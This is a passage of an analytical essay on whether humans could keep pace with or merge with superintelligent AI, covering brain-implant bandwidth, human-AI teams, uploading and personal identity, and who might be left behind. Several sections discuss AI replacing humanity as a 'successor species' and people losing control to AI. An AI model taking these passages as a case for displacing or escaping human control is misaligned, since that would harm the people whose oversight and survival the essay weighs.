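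Results from brain-computer interfaces so far lie at or below the low end of this range. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in May 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second moving a cursor, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Francis Willett reported that an implant had decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. By Zheng and Meister's conversion, that is about 5 bits a second, without accounting for the system's errors, which affected roughly one word in four. Devices that don't need surgery can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported less than half a bit a second for a device worn on the forehead.

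| Channel | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers device | 0.3–0.5 |
| A mouse in the same tests | 4.8–6.4 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | About 5, before errors |
| Neuralink's first patient, 2024 | 8 |
| Fast typing | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| One optic nerve | 1 million to 100 million |

The rows come from different tasks and methods, so small differences between them mean little. The implants are remarkable achievements for people who can't speak or move, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have, and none of these devices lets anyone communicate faster than a healthy person. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that in January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface company. The investment suggests that investors hope for more, but it doesn't show what the technology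 can do.

Better implants will raise the figures, but perhaps not by much. A Scientific American article reposted by Bownds (2025) says that Musk would probably be disappointed if he succeeded, because the brain, not the connection, is the limit. Zheng and Meister call people's false feeling that their minds hold endless thoughts at once "the Musk illusion". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second, although he was writing for Paradromics, a brain-implant company that would presumably prefer a higher limit.

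In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why the gains may shrink. An implant with more electrodes can record more brain activity, and software can decode more of it, but communication also requires the person to choose what to say. A word that is active in the brain may be one that the person is reading, considering or holding back, so faster decoding only gives the person more candidate words to approve. Jiang also doubts that an implant could write a physical skill straight into the brain, because one pianist's pattern of brain activity would have to match another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

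When Jiang published the paper in July 2026, nobody had settled whether the brain contains a faster stream of thought that the body can't express. All of Zheng and Meister's figures come from what people did with ordinary bodies. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted by Zimmer (2024), objected that the figures leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which a person would need to follow an AI's research.

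A 100,000-word report written by an AI contains about 500,000 bits, at one bit a character. A connection running at a million bits a second could deliver it in half a second. Someone reading at 45 bits a second would need about three hours, and by then the AI may have written a thousand more reports.

A person can have a lot of influence while conveying little information. A chief executive can change what ten thousand people do by saying yes or no, which takes one bit. Enhanced people might steer AIs in the same way, using their 10 bits a second only on the most important choices. But they would need to understand those choices and leave almost all other decisions to machines. If the system made a million yes-or-no decisions a second, a person could settle at most ten of them.

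Kurzweil's stronger answer is that the extra neocortex would do some of the thinking itself, so the conscious mind wouldn't have to handle everything. The 10-bit limit applies to the brains people have now, and nobody knows whether it would apply to a brain with new parts. But then the new parts would do most of the thinking, and the old brain might contribute as little as it does when a person waits for a report.

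### Editing genes

Genetic enhancement would avoid the problem of the connection by improving the brain itself, but it would be slow. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in the journal *Cell* that parents who chose the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo. Genetic scores may have improved since, but the children would still need a couple of decades to grow up. At 2.5 points every 25 years, a gain of 15 points would take 150 years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

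Pearce grants that genetic self-enhancement seems "intuitively too slow". He mentions the Flynn effect, the rise of about three IQ points a decade during the twentieth century, as a comparatively puny gain that may have stopped in well-fed countries. But he replies that people won't have to wait for the next generation. Smarter AI would help them design tools to edit both the genes in their own brains and the chemical controls that switch those genes on and off. Smarter people would then design better tools, and so on. This argument applies Chalmers's proportionality thesis to people instead of machines.

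He supports this by pointing out that humans and chimpanzees are genetically very close, so small genetic changes can have enormous effects on intelligence. But those genes act while a brain is growing, so editing them in a forty-year-old, whose brain has already formed, might do very little.

Even if the editing works, Pearce's loop doesn't let people keep pace with AI. The same AI that designs the editing tools can design its own successor, which developers can test on a computer in hours or days. Editing a living brain requires waiting for the cells to respond and then checking for harm, and faster thinking shortens only part of this process, as Amdahl's law implies. AI help could cut the human cycle from decades to years, but it would still be much longer than the AI's. Pearce can accept this because he doubts that digital minds are possible, but anyone who rejects his theory of consciousness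 has less reason to expect co-evolution.

### What a human partner adds

One of the amplification projects Vinge proposed in 1993 was to let teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments. He wanted to know whether a person could use a strong program "to get something even better". Chess players later tried it, and for a while these teams played better than the program alone.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a computer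 and a worse method.

Chess teams of humans and computers were a good example of Vinge's idea, but their advantage over computers alone didn't last. Chess programs kept improving, and people now have little or nothing to add to them in ordinary play. Correspondence chess still allows computer help, and at the top level almost every game ends in a draw.

A simple formula shows why a partner's value shrinks. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in a share a of cases, and a person overrules it in a share o of them. In the cases where the person steps in, the person is right with probability h and the AI would have been right with probability m. Together they are right in a share

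a + o(h − m)

of all cases. Overruling the AI helps only if h is greater than m, so the person has to be good at spotting the machine's mistakes as well as at the task. The most that even a perfect partner can add is 1 − a. When the AI is right 60% of the time, that is 40 percentage points. When it is right 99% of the time, it is one.

Experiments outside chess fit this fairly well. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that combined 370 results from 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

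The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which did better alone. The combination improved the result when people did better, but adding a person made it worse when the AI did. The teams also did worse when the task was to make a decision, and relatively better when it was to create something. These experiments are dated, since nearly all of them used systems much weaker than today's. But if the pattern holds, adding a person will make results worse on more tasks as AI improves.

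A larger experiment with chatbots suggests the same thing. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever methods they normally would. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. An implant might help people supply those details, but it wouldn't by itself teach them which suggestions to trust. The participants weren't doctors, though, and had no training in using the chatbots, so this is weak evidence about what skilled people could do with better tools.

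People can still contribute a lot to some work. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, AI did not beat people in just over a third of cases, and a partner who could identify those cases would have been very valuable. But that share is shrinking quickly as the models improve.

People might also contribute by choosing the goals. The rules of chess fix the aim, but in research or government somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and people could keep that role even if they were worse than AI at everything else. They would then matter to the joint system because of their authority. That could be a good future, but setting goals for a superintelligence wouldn't by itself make people superintelligent, just as owning a hospital doesn't make someone a surgeon.

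### Going first, or following afterwards

People could also make the transition successfully without keeping pace with AI, if they went first. Chalmers notes that superhuman intelligence might first arise through human enhancement, and Vinge hoped for something like this. It looks unlikely at present, because AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, while the best-known brain implants are about as fast as a computer mouse. Enhanced people would probably reach superhuman intelligence first only if developers held AI back for a long time.

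Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that people will limit AI, because enforcing limits would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It argues that people will therefore need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. That need is a good reason to work on fusion, but like Brin's hope for a singularity, it isn't evidence that fusion will arrive in time.

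Humans would be more likely to keep pace in Altman's gradual merger, since enhancement would have decades to improve. Like Kurzweil's account, his avoids most of the conflict between a sudden transition and a shared one by making the transition gradual. People would still have to find something to contribute as the machines improved, but they would have time to look for it.

The other possibility is that people transcend later, after the AIs. Chalmers suggests that superhuman AIs might enhance people because their designers made them value doing so. An AI could go through an intelligence explosion in a week and spend the next fifty years helping people catch up, at whatever speed biology allowed. This is the only version of joint ascent that fits easily with a very sudden break, because it doesn't need premise 2.

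The merge would require the AIs to be willing. In *We're not in the merge*, a reply to Altman's first essay, Hudson (2017) objected that it "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Altman wanted a single team whose members all care about one another, but connecting a person to a machine doesn't make the machine care about the person. People would depend on a far greater intelligence to lift them up, which is closer to the Christian Rapture than anything in Vinge's plans for chess teams and better interfaces.

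## Whether those who crossed would still be themselves, and who would be left out

A friendly superintelligence could offer to help everyone transcend and still kill all who accepted, if the beings it produced were only copies. A person transcends only if the later being is that same person. That being must also be conscious, since otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy the result, and most people would want it to still care about some of the things they had cared about. A perfect copy might be conscious and have all your memories without being you, or you might survive but care about nothing you care about now.

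### One man, two procedures

Chalmers works through the problem with an imaginary man called Dave. In gradual uploading, a tiny machine attaches itself to one of Dave's neurons, learns to imitate it and then replaces it, and other machines do the same for the rest. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze Dave's brain, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and run a model of it on a computer. Many people expect the destructive method to become feasible first.

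Suppose the gradual method replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Swapping 1% for a working substitute seems unlikely to kill him, and if he is the same person each month as he was the month before, he is the same person at the end. Anyone who thinks he dies along the way has to either identify the neuron whose replacement killed him or say that he dies gradually. Chalmers answers that if gradual replacement kills, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains may be killing us too.

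Arguments of this form are unreliable because steps that each seem harmless can add up to a large change. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough of them does. The comparison with ordinary turnover isn't exact either, because a neuron that renews its molecules is still a living cell, while a silicon substitute is not.

The opposing argument starts with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Two conscious beings then exist, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is a copy when the brain survives, destroying the brain can't turn him into the original. Some philosophers reply that Dave is whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave is Dave only if there is no BioDave. On that view, Dave's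 survival depends on what happens to somebody else, which is odd.

Both arguments are persuasive, but they conflict because speeding up the gradual procedure makes it very similar to the destructive one. The figures below are based on an assumed 80 billion neurons.

| Time the replacement takes | Neurons replaced each second | Share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 300 | 0.00000004% |
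| 1 hour | 22 million | 0.003% |
| 1 minute | 1.3 billion | 0.2% |
| 1 second | 80 billion | 10% |
| No time | All of them | 100% |

Chalmers sees no reason why replacing Dave's brain over hours or minutes should differ in principle from replacing it over years. If the process is fast enough, the machines replace such large pieces at a time that he is less sure Dave's consciousness continues unbroken, but he finds no obvious speed at which Dave would die rather than survive.

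A pessimist can look for a difference between slow and fast replacement in the intermediate stages. In the slow version, new neurons work alongside old ones for years. A signal takes roughly a thousandth of a second to pass from one neuron to the next, so if the whole replacement took less time than that, no old neuron could signal to a new one. This difference is real, but it appears only at extreme speeds, and it isn't clear why a person's survival should depend on it. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards thinking that destructive uploading is too, but would hesitate before trying it.

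### What makes someone the same person

Whether Dave would still be himself depends on what a person is. On a biological view, a person is a living organism or its brain, and lasts only as long as that organism or brain does. On a psychological-continuity view, a person lasts as long as a chain of memories, intentions and character traits continues, with each link causing the next. On the pattern view, a person is an arrangement of information, much as a novel is an arrangement of words rather than any one printed copy. Kurzweil takes the pattern view in his 2005 book, comparing himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

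The pattern view has trouble with BioDave and his digital copy, DigiDave, who start with the same pattern. They can't both be Dave, because they are two people and will soon have different thoughts. Kurzweil saw this difficulty and wrote that if somebody copied him while he slept and announced in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he might disagree.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, so that two people wake up with the original person's memories and character. The original can't be identical to both. But if only one half had survived, we would say that the person had survived, and the survival of the other half too can hardly mean that the person died. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a later person,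 not identity. Somebody can have that connection to two people at once.

| View | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that spares the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave dies at some point | Dave dies | Dave is BioDave |
| Psychological continuity | Dave survives | Dave survives, if a scan is the right kind of cause | The theory needs a rule for choosing between two heirs |
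| Pattern | Dave survives | Dave survives | Two people have an equal claim to be Dave |
| Parfit's | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |

Speed by itself makes little difference on any of the four views. It matters more to someone who, like Chalmers, relies on an unbroken stream of consciousness, because a fast enough procedure might interrupt the stream.

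Philosophers haven't settled whether those who crossed would still be themselves. Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. In the 2020 survey, a little over half of respondents said uploading would be death, and just over a quarter said it would be survival.

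There may be no deeper fact about whether a person survives uploading. In that case, Chalmers thinks, gradual uploading would be almost as good as ordinary survival, and even destructive uploading would be reasonably close. This is only partly reassuring, because it makes uploading look better mainly by implying that ordinary survival, such as waking up after a night's sleep, amounts to less than we assume.

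### Schneider on merging

Uploading is supposed to preserve a mind, but the singularity writers also want to improve it. The philosopher Susan Schneider examines this difference in *Artificial You* (2019). She imagines a shop, the Center for Mind Design, where customers buy brain chips for mathematical genius, deep meditation or sharing the thoughts of people they love. She asks how many chips a customer could buy and still be the same person.

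The pattern view makes uploading look safe because the pattern stays the same, but the purpose of an enhancement is to change the pattern. Anyone who holds the view therefore has to say which changes a person can survive, and Schneider finds no good account of where to draw the line. She argues that nobody knows whether a merged being would still be the same person, and that people should be humble about a decision that could end their lives.

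A defender of merging can point out that everyone has already been through an enormous enhancement. An adult's mind differs hugely from a newborn's, and nobody thinks people die by growing up. Chalmers similarly thinks a person could survive enhancement into a wholly different mental architecture if engineers changed one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last.

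I think this answers Schneider well if the merger is slow, but it is much less reassuring if the merger is fast. A child has about twenty years to absorb new abilities into the life they already have. If a brain gained a million times its capacity overnight, the person would have no time to absorb the change, and the old mind would immediately be a tiny part of the new one.

### Whether anyone would be conscious

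All this assumes that an uploaded Dave would have experiences at all. Chalmers defends functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system interact, not on what they are made of. He imagines gradually replacing Dave's neurons, this time with silicon ones that behave exactly like the originals, and considers what could happen to Dave's consciousness.

Consciousness might vanish when a single neuron is replaced, which seems extremely unlikely. Or it might fade, in which case Dave would say he was enjoying a red sunset when his experience had gone grey or lost its sound. He would be completely wrong about his own mind while otherwise thinking normally. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that consciousness would remain throughout and that a complete upload would be conscious. Some object that nobody can explain how silicon could produce consciousness,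 and he replies that nobody can explain how neurons do either.

Pearce denies that a digital computer could host a unified mind. He argues that if 1.3 billion people in China held hands and exchanged signals, they would still be 1.3 billion separate minds. Neurons are also separate cells, so he thinks signals between them can't produce a single subject of experience, even if each cell has a flicker of consciousness. He doesn't think it helps that the neurons for colour and shape fire at the same moment, since people can clap at the same moment without merging. He proposes that brief quantum states, the same ones behind his forecast of co-evolution, unite the parts. He adds that copying a brain's behaviour may miss its experiences, much as you can replay one of Kasparov's games from the written moves without learning what the pieces felt like.

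The quantum part of this is highly contested. The physicist Max Tegmark objects that the brain's warmth destroys such quantum states far too quickly for them to be useful. Pearce accepts that the states are this brief and suggests that the mind is a rapid series of them, like the frames of a film. An experiment would support him only if it found quantum states that match what a person perceives, and not just noise.

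A functionalist can reply to Pearce without relying on the physics. Pearce holds that consciousness affects behaviour, because otherwise it couldn't cause people to talk about it. If binding needs quantum states and silicon neurons lack them, Dave's behaviour should change as his neurons are replaced. He might fail to see a ball as one object, or tell his doctors that something was wrong. Chalmers's argument would then fail at its first step, since the substitutes have to match the original neurons exactly. But if Dave behaves just as before, Pearce has to conclude either that binding survives in silicon or that it has no effect on behaviour.

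Schneider proposes an experiment in which surgeons replace a part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, then ask the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient reported a loss, that would be strong evidence against that kind of chip. A report that nothing was missing would be weaker evidence in the chip's favor, because a chip that copied the neurons' outputs perfectly would produce the same report even if the experience were gone.

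### A mind that has to grow

Vinge worried about identity for another reason. He thought a mind whose capacity stayed the same could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. It would have to grow, and when it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

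Parfit distinguishes two ways in which stages of a life can be related. Two stages are strongly *connected* if the later one has many of the earlier one's memories, aims and affections, and *continuous* if a chain of strongly connected stages runs between them. Suppose a mind keeps 90% of its direct connections over every ten years. It will still have 35% of them after a century, but only about 0.003% after a thousand years, even though nothing dramatic happened in any decade. Someone who cares mainly about continuity will say that the person has survived, while someone who cares about connectedness may feel that somebody else is now living that person's life.

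For a mind running at the speed of a brain, this problem is distant. But an uploaded mind running a million times as fast would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. A person who uploaded on Monday evening could be the stranger by Tuesday morning, before anyone at home had time to say goodbye. Uploads could avoid this by running slowly, but then they would fall behind the AIs again.

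Growth isn't always a loss, and Vinge believed that the mind a person grew into would be everything the person had been and vastly more. Adults have usually given up most of what they wanted at five, and few regret it. But they tend to remember the child they were with affection, and Vinge wasn't sure that a godlike mind would feel even that.

### Whether there would still be a "we"

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows. He thought they could also copy parts of themselves, merge them with parts of others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He considered these abilities essential to such minds.

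If engineers linked two brains as richly as the two halves of one brain are linked, it isn't clear how many people there would be. About 200 million nerve fibres join the halves of a human brain, and people normally experience themselves as one person. Two people in conversation exchange perhaps a dozen bits a second and remain separate people. Vinge suggested that a future ethics might have to distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

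Merging is a problem for the hope that humans and AIs will transcend together, because "together" implies more than one of them. If Ann and Bob merge into one being, it can't be identical to both, for the same reason that two Daves can't both be Dave. On Parfit's view, both might still have what matters if the merged being kept enough of each. But if they merge with an AI a million times larger, the resulting being may remember them only as a big company keeps the records of a corner shop it bought.

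Vinge didn't think the outcome was simply good or bad. He said that people's ideas of good and evil assume isolated minds with limited communication between them, and that much of what we value, including knowledge and memory, "need never be lost". This is hopeful, but a person's knowledge and memory might survive even if the person did not.

### Those outside

A reader of Vinge's 1993 draft pointed out that amplifying individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took this seriously. He wrote that evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be more benign than a superhuman with a core of "fang and talon". His argument counts against the common assumption that enhanced people would be safer than AIs.

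Vinge hoped that people who remained unaltered would be treated benignly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves, though the slaves would actually be in charge. He also recalled Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge loved the idea but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains.

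Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, expects much worse. In The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres asks who will own the computers on which uploaded minds run, and who will get a place on them. Torres argues that because the technology's owners already live in gated communities and build private bunkers, they would never let the masses join them. This prediction is too confident, because the same companies have so far made their money by selling AI to as many people as possible. But the question about ownership is a good one, because an upload would depend on somebody's computers for every moment of its existence, far more than a customer depends on a shop.

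Torres also objects that merging would amount to replacement. Uploaded people would have no bodies and could share memories until the boundaries between them broke down, so Torres classes them as a new species, "digital posthumans". Pacemakers and cochlear implants, by contrast, improve human life without ending it. Torres moves rather quickly from a change of species to a change of persons. If the psychological view is right, Dave could survive as a member of a different species. But if everyone uploaded, the biological human species would still end, and someone may reasonably care about that even if no individual dies.

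Some people think it would be no tragedy if AIs replaced humans. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The best argument for this view is that AIs would be like our children, and parents don't usually mind that their children will outlive them and run the world. If what matters is that there are minds who understand the universe and enjoy living in it, it may not matter much what they are made of.

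The comparison has limits, because most parents don't expect their children to push them aside. It also requires the AIs to be conscious. If Pearce is right, a galaxy full of digital successors would contain no conscious beings. Parfit's view also supports this case less than it might seem to. He thought identity unimportant because psychological connections matter more, and an AI trained from scratch has no such connections to any particular person. It would be an heir at best, so nobody living now would transcend through it.

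### Musk's post

The dispute over replacement became more heated on 5 October 2026, when Elon Musk posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk and Altman had both used the metaphor before, but in August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk hoped that humans were not just the biological boot loader.

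*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning but was still concerned about safety.

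The post fits both readings. Superintelligence could spread to the stars while people live happily on Earth, and Musk did not say that people should disappear. But the success he described doesn't require them to survive, and a bootloader is no longer needed once the main program is running.

Musk's other remarks support different readings. In July he told The Economist that it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge of humans, and Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he expected people to lose meaningful control within ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had already concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk seemed not so concerned about whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți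 și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that Musk said on a 1 December podcast that he wanted a future where humanity and AI both thrive. That statement is the clearest evidence for the milder reading, though he made it after two months of criticism.

### Falling prices, free choice and lack of time

Defenders of merging usually answer the worry that only an elite could do it by pointing to falling prices. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that only the rich can afford a new technology when it barely works, and that it is nearly free by the time it works well. He put the delay at about a decade and expected it to shrink to a few years. Mobile phones followed this course, and chatbots spread even faster. Musk goes further, predicting that AI and robots will produce so much that everyone will have the best medical care, food and housing.

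Musk's answer deals with poverty more than with exclusion. A person could have excellent food and medicine and still be one of the chimpanzees in his comparison. Kurzweil's answer is more relevant because it is about access to the enhancements themselves, but how much it helps depends on the speed of the transition. If everyone follows the same path but some start later, the early group's lead depends on how fast ability doubles.

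| Delay before others get access | Lead if ability doubles every two years | Every year | Every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 times | 1.06 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 67 million times |
| 3 years | 2.8 times | 8 times | Past any likely limit |

The last column uses roughly the pace of AI software in Davidson and Houlden's median case, and assumes that connected people improve as fast as the software. A delay of three years is unfair but bearable at the slower rates, but at the fastest rate, even one year would leave latecomers facing beings who could do almost anything to them, including deciding whether prices should fall. Building the factories and operating on eight billion people would also take time, even if the design were free.

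The other common defence is that people would be free to choose. Altman imagines that some people will plug in and many won't, and Torres says AI utopians hope for a superintelligence that transforms those who want it. This would answer most objections if people who declined could still live well. But The Nation quotes Kurzweil as warning that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If he is right, people would have to choose between merging and disappearing, which few would call a free choice.

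People also need time to learn what they are choosing. Chalmers expects most of us to accept uploading once we see friends and relatives go through it in stages and behave as they always did. In a month-long transition, there would be hardly any such friends to watch. Their testimony would be imperfect evidence anyway, because DigiDave would sincerely insist that he was Dave whether he was or not.

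People who died before the merger reached them would also be left out. About sixty million people die each year, so if the merger took fifty years to reach everyone, it would come too late for some three billion. Chalmers mentions that people with enough money can already have their brains frozen after death, though nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough to bring them back. He also considers whether a superintelligence could rebuild the dead from recordings and writings, and says his own strategy is to write about the singularity, in case somebody reconstructs him to prove him wrong. Reconstruction would probably work less well for most people, who leave far fewer records than a well-known philosopher.

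If AIs went first and then helped people across, they could in principle offer everyone the same terms, which would prevent a human elite. If people rushed across on their own, the first to go would probably have to use the quick destructive method, which Chalmers trusts less than the slow one. If that method produced only copies, the people left behind would be the survivors, just as the man left in the field is the lucky one on some readings of Matthew.
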